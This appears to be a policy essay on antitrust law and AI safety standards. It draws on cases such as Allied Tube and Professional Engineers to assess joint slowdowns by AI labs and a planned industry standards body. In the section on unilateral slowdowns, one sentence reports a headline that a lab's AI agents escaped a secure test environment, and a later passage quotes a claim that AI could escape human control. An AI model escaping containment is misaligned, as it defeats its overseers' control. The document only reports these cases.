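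ASME's committees may now rewrite an unclear question so that it has a yes-or-no answer. In 1971 somebody could have asked whether a cutoff may include a delay if it still stops the fuel at the required water level, and the answer would have been yes. But the 2024 guide still lists "informal responses" as a way to answer inquiries. An AI association that allows informal responses should publish them too and stop committee members from sending them on their own, since M&M's customers evidently took an "unofficial" letter seriously.

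## When a vote is packed and governments adopt the result: the Allied Tube case

Nine years after M&M used a letter to shut Hydrolevel out of the market, steel companies kept a rival product out of a safety code by paying for votes. The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the leading ruling on whether companies escape antitrust liability when governments copy a private standard into law.

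### Steel, plastic and the National Electrical Code

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through the walls and floors of a building. Almost all of it was steel in 1980, when Indian Head, through its subsidiary Carlon, began offering conduit made of polyvinyl chloride, a plastic. It claimed that plastic conduit bent more easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

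Carlon needed its product included in the National Electrical Code because exclusion could reduce its sales, both through the law and through the choices of private buyers. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which had more than 31,500 members from industry, labour, insurance, government and the fire service, revised the Code every three years. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia adopted it word for word, and 19 other states adopted it with only minor changes. Many contractors and distributors avoided products that fell outside the Code, UL and similar laboratories normally wouldn't certify them, and many insurers wouldn't cover buildings that didn't conform to the Code.

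### Two hundred and thirty new members

An NFPA panel rejected plastic conduit, then later accepted it. The proposal next needed a simple majority of the members present at the May 1980 annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its own sales agents, and they agreed to keep plastic conduit out of the 1981 Code.

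The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote no. Allied alone brought 155, including executives, sales agents, employees of two divisions that didn't sell electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. They spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

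The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, about 70% of the other members who voted favoured plastic (390 to 164).

Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board of directors, which let the vote stand because the steel companies had not violated the rules, although they had circumvented them. The NFPA later accepted plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in the 1984 Code, and for all buildings in the 1987 Code.

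Indian Head sued in October 1981. Allied admitted that it had conspired with the other steel companies to exclude plastic conduit and that it had a financial interest in doing so. The jury, applying the rule of reason, found that Allied had broken none of the NFPA's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still found that Allied had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million.

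### What following the rules was worth

On paper, the NFPA's process had many of the usual features of due process. Membership was open, a panel reviewed the proposal, and the losing side could appeal. According to the oral argument transcript in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), the jury found that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal.

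The justices held that complying with an association's rules doesn't by itself make a company's conduct lawful. Private standards can help competition, but only if the association's rules have enough safeguards to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

The NFPA's open membership was part of the problem, because a company could pay people to join. A cap on each interest category's share of the votes, like ANSI's, would have made the scheme harder but might not have stopped it, since a steel company could have enrolled friendly contractors as users. An AI association would be just as vulnerable to packing if it let a lab's employees, resellers and contractors join and vote as individuals. It could give each corporate group a single vote, require voters to disclose who paid their expenses, and close the voting list before it publishes a contested draft.

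### Why petitioning immunity failed

The trial judge threw out the jury's verdict because of petitioning immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against truck companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply, because the Act regulates business rather than politics, and because punishing such campaigns might interfere with the right to petition the government. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same rule to companies that jointly lobby officials.

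Allied argued that influencing the NFPA was lobbying, since state and local governments were almost certain to adopt whatever the NFPA decided. The trial judge agreed that the NFPA was "akin to a legislature". The Second Circuit reversed, and the Supreme Court affirmed the reversal by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that immunity depends on the source, context and nature of the restraint.

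Immunity depends on who actually imposed the restraint. If valid government action causes the harm, the companies that asked for the action have absolute immunity. But Indian Head had recovered damages only for sales it lost because of the exclusion itself, not for the Code's adoption into law. Brennan refused to treat the NFPA as a legislature merely because legislatures routinely copied its text. No government had given it official authority, its voters weren't accountable to the public, and many of them stood to gain from weaker competition.

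A private restraint can still be immune if it is incidental to a valid effort to influence the government. Brennan accepted that Allied genuinely wanted to influence legislation, but he thought this wasn't enough. Otherwise competitors could agree on a price and escape liability by recommending the same price to a government rate-setter. He also thought it didn't matter that packing the meeting may have been the most effective way to change the law, since the same can be true of bribery.

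The context was a private standards process, which antitrust law allows only on the understanding that members will conduct it in a nonpartisan way, a condition that doesn't apply to politicians and lobbyists. Allied had organised the votes that made the decision, rather than just trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. The NFPA's members also included people who made, distributed and bought conduit, so an agreement to leave plastic out of the Code was partly an implicit agreement not to trade in it. Brennan called Allied's conduct "commercial activity with a political impact".

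Allied's sincere concern about fires didn't change the result. Brennan contrasted the case with a civil rights boycott of white merchants, which the Court had protected in 1982. The boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment and didn't stand to profit from reduced competition. An AI lab that votes against a rival's safety method may honestly believe the method is dangerous, but it will usually also gain if the rival can't sell its model.

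### What the ruling left open

The holding is narrow. It covers a party with an economic interest that exercises decision-making authority in a private association of market participants, and it removes immunity only for the harm a standard causes by its own force in the marketplace. Even when a defendant loses immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove an antitrust violation. The justices had agreed to consider whether Allied's conduct violated the Sherman Act but declined to decide it, so the jury's verdict stood without their endorsement.

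Companies can still lobby governments together and run publicity campaigns with full antitrust immunity. They can also argue their case "vigorously" within a nonpartisan standards body, as long as their scientific evidence is accurate. The ruling doesn't cover associations whose voting members have expertise but no economic interest in suppressing competition. Because Indian Head hadn't sought damages for harm caused by government adoption, the justices didn't have to decide who, if anyone, would be liable for it.

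They also didn't say how much recruiting is too much. At oral argument, Justice Scalia asked whether the steel companies could have telephoned existing members and urged them to attend. Indian Head's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, thought this would probably have been lawful. When Chief Justice Rehnquist pressed him for a cut-off, Yerman said there probably wouldn't have been a lawsuit if Allied had brought ten people when it normally brought five. An AI association can't derive a numerical limit from this, but it can reasonably assume that paying for a bloc of new voters who take no part in the discussion goes too far.

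A justice also asked Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, about a hypothetical rule that gave the steel companies a veto over changes to the Code. Frankel didn't claim that immunity would apply, and Brennan cited the concession in his opinion. AI labs that gave themselves a veto when they founded an association would also have difficulty claiming immunity, even if they had recruited nobody to pack a vote.

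### The dissent

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought Allied had a better claim to immunity than the railroads in *Noerr*. The railroads had hoped that a publicity campaign might eventually lead to legislation, while the NFPA was writing text that most states were nearly certain to enact. If legislatures had held their own hearings and drafted their own codes, Allied and its supporters could have testified against plastic with complete immunity, whatever their motives.

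White also worried about the more than 400 private organisations that wrote codes and standards. Governments relied on these organisations because their members understood the products, and most people who understood the products worked for companies that made or sold them. He predicted that these people would keep quiet about a dangerous product if speaking up could lead to treble damages. He wrote that Allied would have done the same damage to Indian Head, and risked the same lawsuit, even if it had won the vote by honest argument.

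Brennan replied that the ruling applied to people who exercise decision-making authority, not to those who merely try to persuade. This answers only part of the objection, because many experts on standards committees do both. White had a stronger point when he complained that "context and nature" gave lower courts little guidance, and Brennan himself described the case as "close to the line". The comparison with a legislature is less convincing, because Allied's recruits answered to the company rather than to voters, who can hold legislators responsible for a bad code.

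### Harm that comes from government decisions

Two appeals courts have since dealt with the harm that Indian Head left out of its claim. One was the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (Canby, 1994). Joor made steel tanks for storing hazardous liquids underground. Sessions repaired leaking tanks by lining them with epoxy, which was cheaper than digging them up and replacing them.

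Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee that was revising a model fire code. He told its members that lining a tank was unsafe and would void its UL certification. The second claim was false, and the trial court found that he had lied. After Sessions had made its presentation and left the room, Robbins persuaded the subcommittee to require the removal of leaking tanks, which effectively banned lining. The Western Fire Chiefs Association, whose voting members were all public employees, approved the change. Local fire officials then began refusing permits to Sessions, and its business collapsed.

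The trial court held Joor liable, but the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Sessions hadn't shown that it lost any customers where lining was still allowed. All its proven losses came from officials who refused permits, so Joor was immune even though it had lied. Canby reasoned that to hold Joor liable, a court would have to determine whether Robbins had caused each official's decision. The Supreme Court's earlier rulings on immunity were meant to avoid that kind of inquiry.

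In *Geomatrix, LLC v. NSF International* (2023), the Sixth Circuit extended this reasoning to septic systems. NSF's Standard 40 sets minimum requirements for treating household wastewater, and at least 37 states have adopted it in their regulations. Geomatrix's system treated the water in sandy soil instead of in an aerated tank, and NSF certified it in 2014. Geomatrix alleged that, starting in 2017, competitors on NSF's committee conspired with NSF to disparage systems like its own and move them to a different standard. State regulators became reluctant to approve the product, and in 2018 Geomatrix decided not to continue its certification.

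The Sixth Circuit first asked what harm Geomatrix had suffered, and then whether government or private action had caused it. If private action had, the court would also have asked whether the harm was incidental to a valid effort to influence the government. It didn't reach that question because NSF had never changed the standard or removed the product's eligibility, and state regulators had made the decisions that kept Geomatrix out of the market. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Geomatrix hadn't needed state approval and its losses had come solely from damage to the standard's value in the market.

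*Geomatrix* is the more worrying precedent for AI standards. The fire chiefs who voted for Joor's proposal had no financial interest in tanks, but NSF's committee included manufacturers, as an AI committee would include labs. The case is a limited guide, because the court dismissed it before anyone had tested the allegations. Geomatrix also argued that NSF had packed its committees, but only on appeal, not in its complaint.

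Together, the rulings mean that antitrust law offers less protection against a corrupted standard once governments rely on it. A victim may have other remedies, although both courts also rejected the state-law claims before them. In *Geomatrix*, Judge Murphy agreed with the result but doubted that petitioning immunity should block a fraud claim under state law. He read the immunity as a rule about antitrust statutes rather than a constitutional right to deceive officials.

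### One packed AI vote, before and after adoption

Suppose an association's cyber standard accepts only safeguards that run on a developer's own servers. A small developer proposes that the standard also accept models whose training has removed their ability to write attack code. An expert panel approves the proposal. A large lab then pays 60 of its contractors and resellers to join the association and vote no, and the proposal narrowly fails. The developer loses $10 million in profits from hospitals that would have bought its model.

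| | No state has adopted the standard | The losses begin only after a state adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Why hospitals don't buy | They or their insurers choose to rely on the standard | State law forbids them to use a model that fails |
| Source of the harm | The standard's own force in the marketplace | The state's decision |
| Is the large lab immune? | No, under *Allied Tube* | Yes, under *Sessions* and *Geomatrix* |
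| Most the developer could recover under antitrust law | $30 million, plus legal fees | Nothing |

The large lab did the same thing in both versions. In the first, the developer would still have to prove that the packed vote harmed competition, but in the second it would lose even if it had a recording of the lab's executives planning the vote.

A real developer would probably have losses from both before and after adoption. If it lost $4 million before and $6 million after, it might recover up to $12 million for the earlier losses. It would need good evidence of why each hospital turned it down. Even in *Allied Tube*, Frankel told the justices that Indian Head had never separated its market losses from those caused by legislation. The developer would also need to frame its complaint carefully. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that the alleged conspiracy had done some damage in the market,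 but treated it as incidental because the complaint mainly attributed the lost sales to state regulators.

### When a state lets market participants use its power

The state-action defence is separate from petitioning immunity, which protects companies that ask a government to act, and it covers conduct that counts as the state's own. It dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't prevent California from restricting the sale of raisins to support their price. Since *Midcal* (1980), private parties can use the defence only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

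In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the second condition to a state agency. State law required six of the dental board's eight members to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. By 2003 non-dentists had begun whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained, mostly about the prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board also suggested that shopping malls expel the non-dentists. State law didn't mention teeth whitening, and no state official had reviewed the letters.

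The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. An agency needs active supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers work in the market it regulates. The supervisor can't be an active market participant, and must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure behind it, with the power to veto or change it. The state also has to make an actual decision, because the "mere potential" for supervision isn't enough.

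This test is stricter than the constitutional one in *Consumers' Research*, where the FCC's legal control over a private administrator was enough. A state could have full authority over a private AI standards body and still leave the body's members open to antitrust claims if no official examined their decisions. A state official would have to consider whether the time limit and pass mark made sense, not just check that the body had followed ANSI's procedures.

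The defence rests on respect for state sovereignty, so it wouldn't cover a body that acts only under federal authority. Congress would have to exempt such a body. But the defence could matter a lot for state AI laws. If a state created an AI safety board, filled most of its seats with lab employees and let it tell hospitals which models were illegal, the board would closely resemble North Carolina's dental board.

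Justice Alito, in dissent, argued that the dental board was a state agency and therefore exempt, however self-interested its members were. States had staffed such boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act. He also asked what a "controlling number" meant, and whether a minority that could block decisions would count. This would matter for an AI board that required a two-thirds vote, because just over a third of its members could block a decision. The state could avoid the uncertainty by having an official without industry ties approve each important decision, but that official would need enough technical help to disagree with the labs.

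## When a safety standard becomes an agreement to limit competition

In *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, companies misused a standard to keep a rival out. AI labs could also break antitrust law without targeting anyone, by agreeing to compete less with each other. A test method can turn into such an agreement if it also includes rules for what labs do with the results.

### From a shared test to a shared slowdown

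The table lists five agreements that AI labs might make about a cyberattack test, in order of rising legal risk.

| What the labs agree to do | What each lab still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same test method | Whether to test, what to publish and when to release | Low |
| Report results in the same format | When to release | Low, unless the reports reveal business plans |
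| Treat the same score as dangerous | What to do with a dangerous model | Moderate |
| Not release a model that fails | How to fix the model | High |
| Develop or release all models more slowly | Very little about timing | Highest |

The antitrust risk rises when labs give up more of the decisions on which they compete. A shared test method leaves those decisions to each lab and probably helps competition, since customers can compare models more easily. A shared reporting format also helps customers, as long as the labs don't use it to exchange information about prices or launch dates.

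A shared threshold raises more antitrust concern. If every lab calls a model dangerous once it completes half the attacks in a test, each can still add safeguards, restrict access or release the model anyway. But each lab can also guess how its rivals will respond, and may be more willing to delay a release if it expects them to delay too. Felstead notes that courts don't treat this mutual anticipation as an illegal agreement. Private assurances about what each lab will do at the threshold, however, could count as one.

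When labs promise not to release a failing model, they agree to limit what they sell, and courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements that limit output. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that goes further. When one developer's model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, the others also stop developing and deploying similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If Lab A's model fails and those of Labs B and C pass, a simple promise keeps only Lab A's model off the market, while the scheme might delay all three.

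Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn such a contract under the per se rule. Each lab could instead sign its own contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one model failed. This arrangement might still work like a joint limit on output, but objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the case for the rule of reason. Felstead compares this to sports, where courts apply that more lenient test because teams can't stage a match without agreeing on rules. The comparison seems weak, because a lab can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

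Hovenkamp is more optimistic about promises not to deploy unsafe models, provided that a properly constructed standards body sets the rules. A court is most likely to accept a promise that covers only models that fail a published test. A general slowdown lacks even that justification, because it would also hold back models that pass.

A lab can lawfully slow down by itself. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune, which also published *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI. Felstead points out that a promise to stop competing could be unilateral, but the other project would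 presumably have to agree to the help. That could turn OpenAI's policy into an agreement between competitors.

A safety purpose can't justify some side agreements. Two labs might agree not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford more testing, or one might take business customers and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work. Courts would normally treat these deals as price fixing and market division, even if the labs spent all the extra money on safety.

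### The engineers who wouldn't compete on price

The hardest precedent for a slowdown agreement to overcome is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred members from giving a client price information until the client had chosen an engineer. The client could then negotiate a fee, and turn to another engineer if talks failed, but couldn't compare prices beforehand. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

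The government sued in 1972. The Society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, hasty work and endanger the public. The trial court ruled against the Society without deciding whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the question didn't need to be decided. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only effects on competition, and the Society's defence was based on the assumption that competition itself was the problem, which Justice Stevens called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

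He also rejected a special rule for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

AI labs make much the same argument when they say that competition forces them to cut corners on safety. They may well be right, but under this ruling, proving it wouldn't be enough to defend a joint slowdown. They would have to show that the agreement helped competition, for instance by giving customers information they couldn't get otherwise, whereas the engineers' rule kept information from customers. This would be much easier to show for a shared test than for a shared delay.

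The ruling leaves room for narrower rules. The Society could ask the trial court to let it adopt a guideline aimed at deceptively low bids. An AI association could similarly forbid its members to advertise misleading test scores. Stevens noted that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how companies market their products that had no anticompetitive effect and served mainly to protect the public or shield the seller from liability. The largest labs would have trouble showing that an agreement to withhold models had no anticompetitive effect.

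Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the engineers should lose but didn't join this part of the opinion. He wanted to leave open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules. Even if they could, he thought the Society's ban was far too broad, since it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about a project. A lab defending a promise tied to one danger could cite Blackmun's opinion, but that opinion is a minority view about professions.

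The remedy could matter to an association as much as the verdict. The courts barred the Society from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and the Supreme Court rejected its argument that this violated free speech. An association that organised an illegal slowdown might lose the right to recommend slower releases to its members, although it could still ask the government to require them.

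### The car makers' agreement on pollution controls

Competitors can also use a safety programme to avoid competing on safety. In the early 1950s researchers found that car exhaust was a major cause of smog, and the federal government encouraged car makers to develop pollution controls together, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. In 1955 the companies signed an agreement to share patents and technical data through a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

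According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), the agreement also barred each company from releasing information about a pollution device, or announcing that it would use one, unless the others agreed. A company that solved the problem early therefore couldn't advertise a cleaner car and pressure the rest to catch up. Real, a federal judge in California, thought that sharing patents was lawful in itself but called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular".

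In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying outsiders' patents. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing criminal charges, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The companies settled that October through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing and refused to settle on terms that included an admission others could use to sue them for damages. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the judgment the following March.

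The decree in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* barred automakers from sharing confidential information about pollution controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with the court's order (Curtis, 1981). In 1981 the companies and the Justice Department tried to relax the decree, but Judge Curtis found that they had skipped the public notice and comment required by law.

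The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research and joint statements to regulators. It still prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls, limit each company's freedom to choose installation dates, or stop companies from filing their own statements with regulators. A company that agreed with a competitor to restrict publicity about its research had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. These restrictions lasted another five years.

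The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the car makers had broken the law, and the decree is much weaker authority than the engineers' case. But it shows that enforcers may object to an agreement that slows safety work, even one that grew out of cooperation the government had encouraged.

The 1982 terms would also work well for AI. Labs could develop a cyber test together, but each should remain free to run a harder one, announce a better safeguard or tell a regulator that the shared test is too easy. An association that required its members' consent before a lab published results from a tougher test would repeat the car makers' mistake.

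Antitrust law did little to help the people who breathed the smog. States, cities and others brought more than 30 lawsuits asking the courts to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. An appeals court rejected their claims for damages, and in 1973 Judge Real dismissed the rest. He assumed the companies had agreed to delay, but reasoned that smog was a public nuisance and that antitrust law could protect only competition.

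People harmed because an AI test was too easy might face the same problem. If labs secretly agreed to keep a cyber test easy, a hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack might have a weaker antitrust claim than a customer who bought a worse model than competition would have produced.

### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. He suggested that the government mediate talks between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals that day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think the companies needed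 to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. He didn't name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation could keep new competitors out, and that an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other.

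This is a good reason to look at the two requests together, but its strength depends on the regulation. California's SB 53, for example, imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out. A rule that required every small developer to buy an expensive cyber test would support Ferguson's suspicion much better.

The administration also dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than Amodei's waiver for safety conversations. Permission to discuss how to test a model would be at the low-risk end of the table, and permission to agree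 on its release date would be at the high-risk end.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They hope to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The case appeared to still be pending in early December, with no reported ruling.

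The subscribers' first difficulty will be proving an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that the industry should slow down without committing their companies to anything, and petitioning immunity would protect a joint request for government action. Evidence that the labs had exchanged schedules or promised to delay particular models would make the case much stronger. To recover damages, the subscribers would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that customers received worse service as a result.

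The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could escape human control if the companies decide on safety through private, self-serving agreements. His worry about who sets the terms of a slowdown is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a complaint that customers will lose out if AI improves more slowly.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

The argument for an antitrust exemption begins with a lab that wants to pause development but expects its rivals to keep going. If it pauses alone, it loses customers, and the dangerous technology may arrive just as soon. A joint pause could solve this problem, but this kind of cooperation carries the greatest antitrust risk.

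Felstead argues that fear of liability can discourage even lawful cooperation. A company deciding whether to share a safety finding has to consider legal fees, bad publicity and possible treble damages. The subscribers' suit gives the company's lawyers a concrete reason to worry, even if it fails. Guidance from the agencies wouldn't prevent such suits.

Congress has created antitrust exemptions before, and the engineers' ruling says that requests for one belong there. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats and help each other deal with them without violating antitrust law. Felstead supports a similar exemption, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, for serious risks from advanced AI models. It would cover exchanges of information and assistance, but it wouldn't clearly cover a promise to stop training or selling models. The government could still seek a court order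 against anticompetitive conduct.

Opponents reply that the labs can already do most of the useful work. Felstead concedes that joint testing and sharing incident reports may be unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems, and Miller sees several existing routes to cooperation. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and limits damages if the participants notify the government. These protections cover the participating companies, unlike the Act's protections for standards developers. Labs could probably rely on them to develop a cyber test together, but the protections generally don't cover agreements that restrict what the participants sell.

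Felstead proposes amending that law to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, as long as the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. A government requirement would be simpler for antitrust purposes, because labs that pause to comply with the law aren't making an illegal agreement. It could also bind a lab that refused to join the others. But Congress has yet to pass any of its main AI bills, and a dangerous model could arrive before it does.

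Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until better political leadership arrives. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey that asked how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. The experts it quotes were more measured than Hanley and Rao, and most preferred guidance to an exemption.

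The experts' reasons differed. One thought a standards body could address safety concerns under existing law. Another said the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives, so the government should regulate them in advance. A third warned that weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with the engineers' ruling. At least one was open to an exemption, out of fear of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear rules.

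The case for protecting the exchange of safety information is fairly strong, because labs need to learn quickly about dangerous behaviour and customers lose little when labs share what they know. An antitrust exemption for joint slowdowns is much harder to justify if the companies themselves decide when to start and stop. If Congress wants to make joint pauses possible before it creates a full regulatory system, it could let a public official approve each pause, publish the reasons and set an end date.

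### Where an evaluation standard falls

An evaluation standard with only a test method and a reporting format belongs at the low-risk end of the table. Adding a pass mark moves it to the middle, because buyers and labs may start to treat the mark as a condition of release. The standard stays in the middle as long as each lab decides independently what to do about a failing score.

Membership rules can bring a standard closer to an agreement to limit competition, even if the test stays the same. If an association fines or expels members that release failing models, the pass mark becomes an agreement among members not to sell those models. Informal pressure can have the same effect. The engineers' Society said it had never enforced its ban, but the trial court found that it had policed the ban by contacting members and prospective clients.

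A promise to withhold a model that fails a safety test would be easier to defend if it covered only that model, relied on a published test and ended once an outside tester confirmed that the lab had fixed the problem. Letting members vote on when a rival could resume sales, or requiring every lab to stop work after one failure, would make the promise harder to defend. An association could avoid most of the antitrust risk by sending the test result to a regulator and leaving the release decision to the regulator and the individual lab.

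The standard should also set a minimum. If it requires labs to spend at least 40 hours attacking their own models, they can still compete by testing for longer. Capping that time at 40 hours, or allowing labs to publish only the agreed score, would limit competition on safety itself, even if every lab could still release its model whenever it liked.

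## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI measured against these rules

By early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently published no charter, membership rules or test method for it, and most of what outsiders knew came from a few news reports in September.

### What the companies have confirmed

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It traced the idea to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July essay by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis called for a federally overseen body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board.

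The other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says the three companies were talking before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, describes a plan to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most other accounts repeat that story without independently confirming it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says The Next Web hadn't verified it. No later report seems to say whether the launch is on schedule.

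李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists people the working group has discussed for the top posts. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, but 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

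Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both have ties that SAFA would need to manage. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR would presumably want SAFA to recognise it as an auditor.

### How the federal version stalled

All three companies initially proposed bodies that the government would run or oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June, which proposed a stronger CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (now CAISSI). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight.

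The Trump administration considered a plan close to Hassabis's version. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI standards body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Officials drafted an executive order, but it went no further.

Accounts of the reason differ a little, but they could all be true. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then reportedly told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

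### What SAFA would do, and for whom

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors. Nobody has reported what it could do to a lab that ignored its rules.

The auditor qualifications need more care than the incident rules because three companies would decide who is fit to inspect them. Only evaluators who already had good relations with the labs could meet a requirement such as five years' experience with unreleased frontier models, though it might sound like a quality check. The qualifications could also matter almost immediately, since the White House's task force has told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December.

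The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, and CEPA notes that the government has also had a classified benchmarking process since June. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether CAISI had the money and authority it needed, and CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

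Adding tests would help if CAISI could check SAFA's results against its own. But the public might never see the comparison, because the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press. If SAFA published its scores and CAISI didn't, outsiders would have only the industry's scores.

Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models scored high enough on benchmarks that SAFA chooses. An excluded developer would avoid some work at first but might later have to meet rules it had no part in writing.

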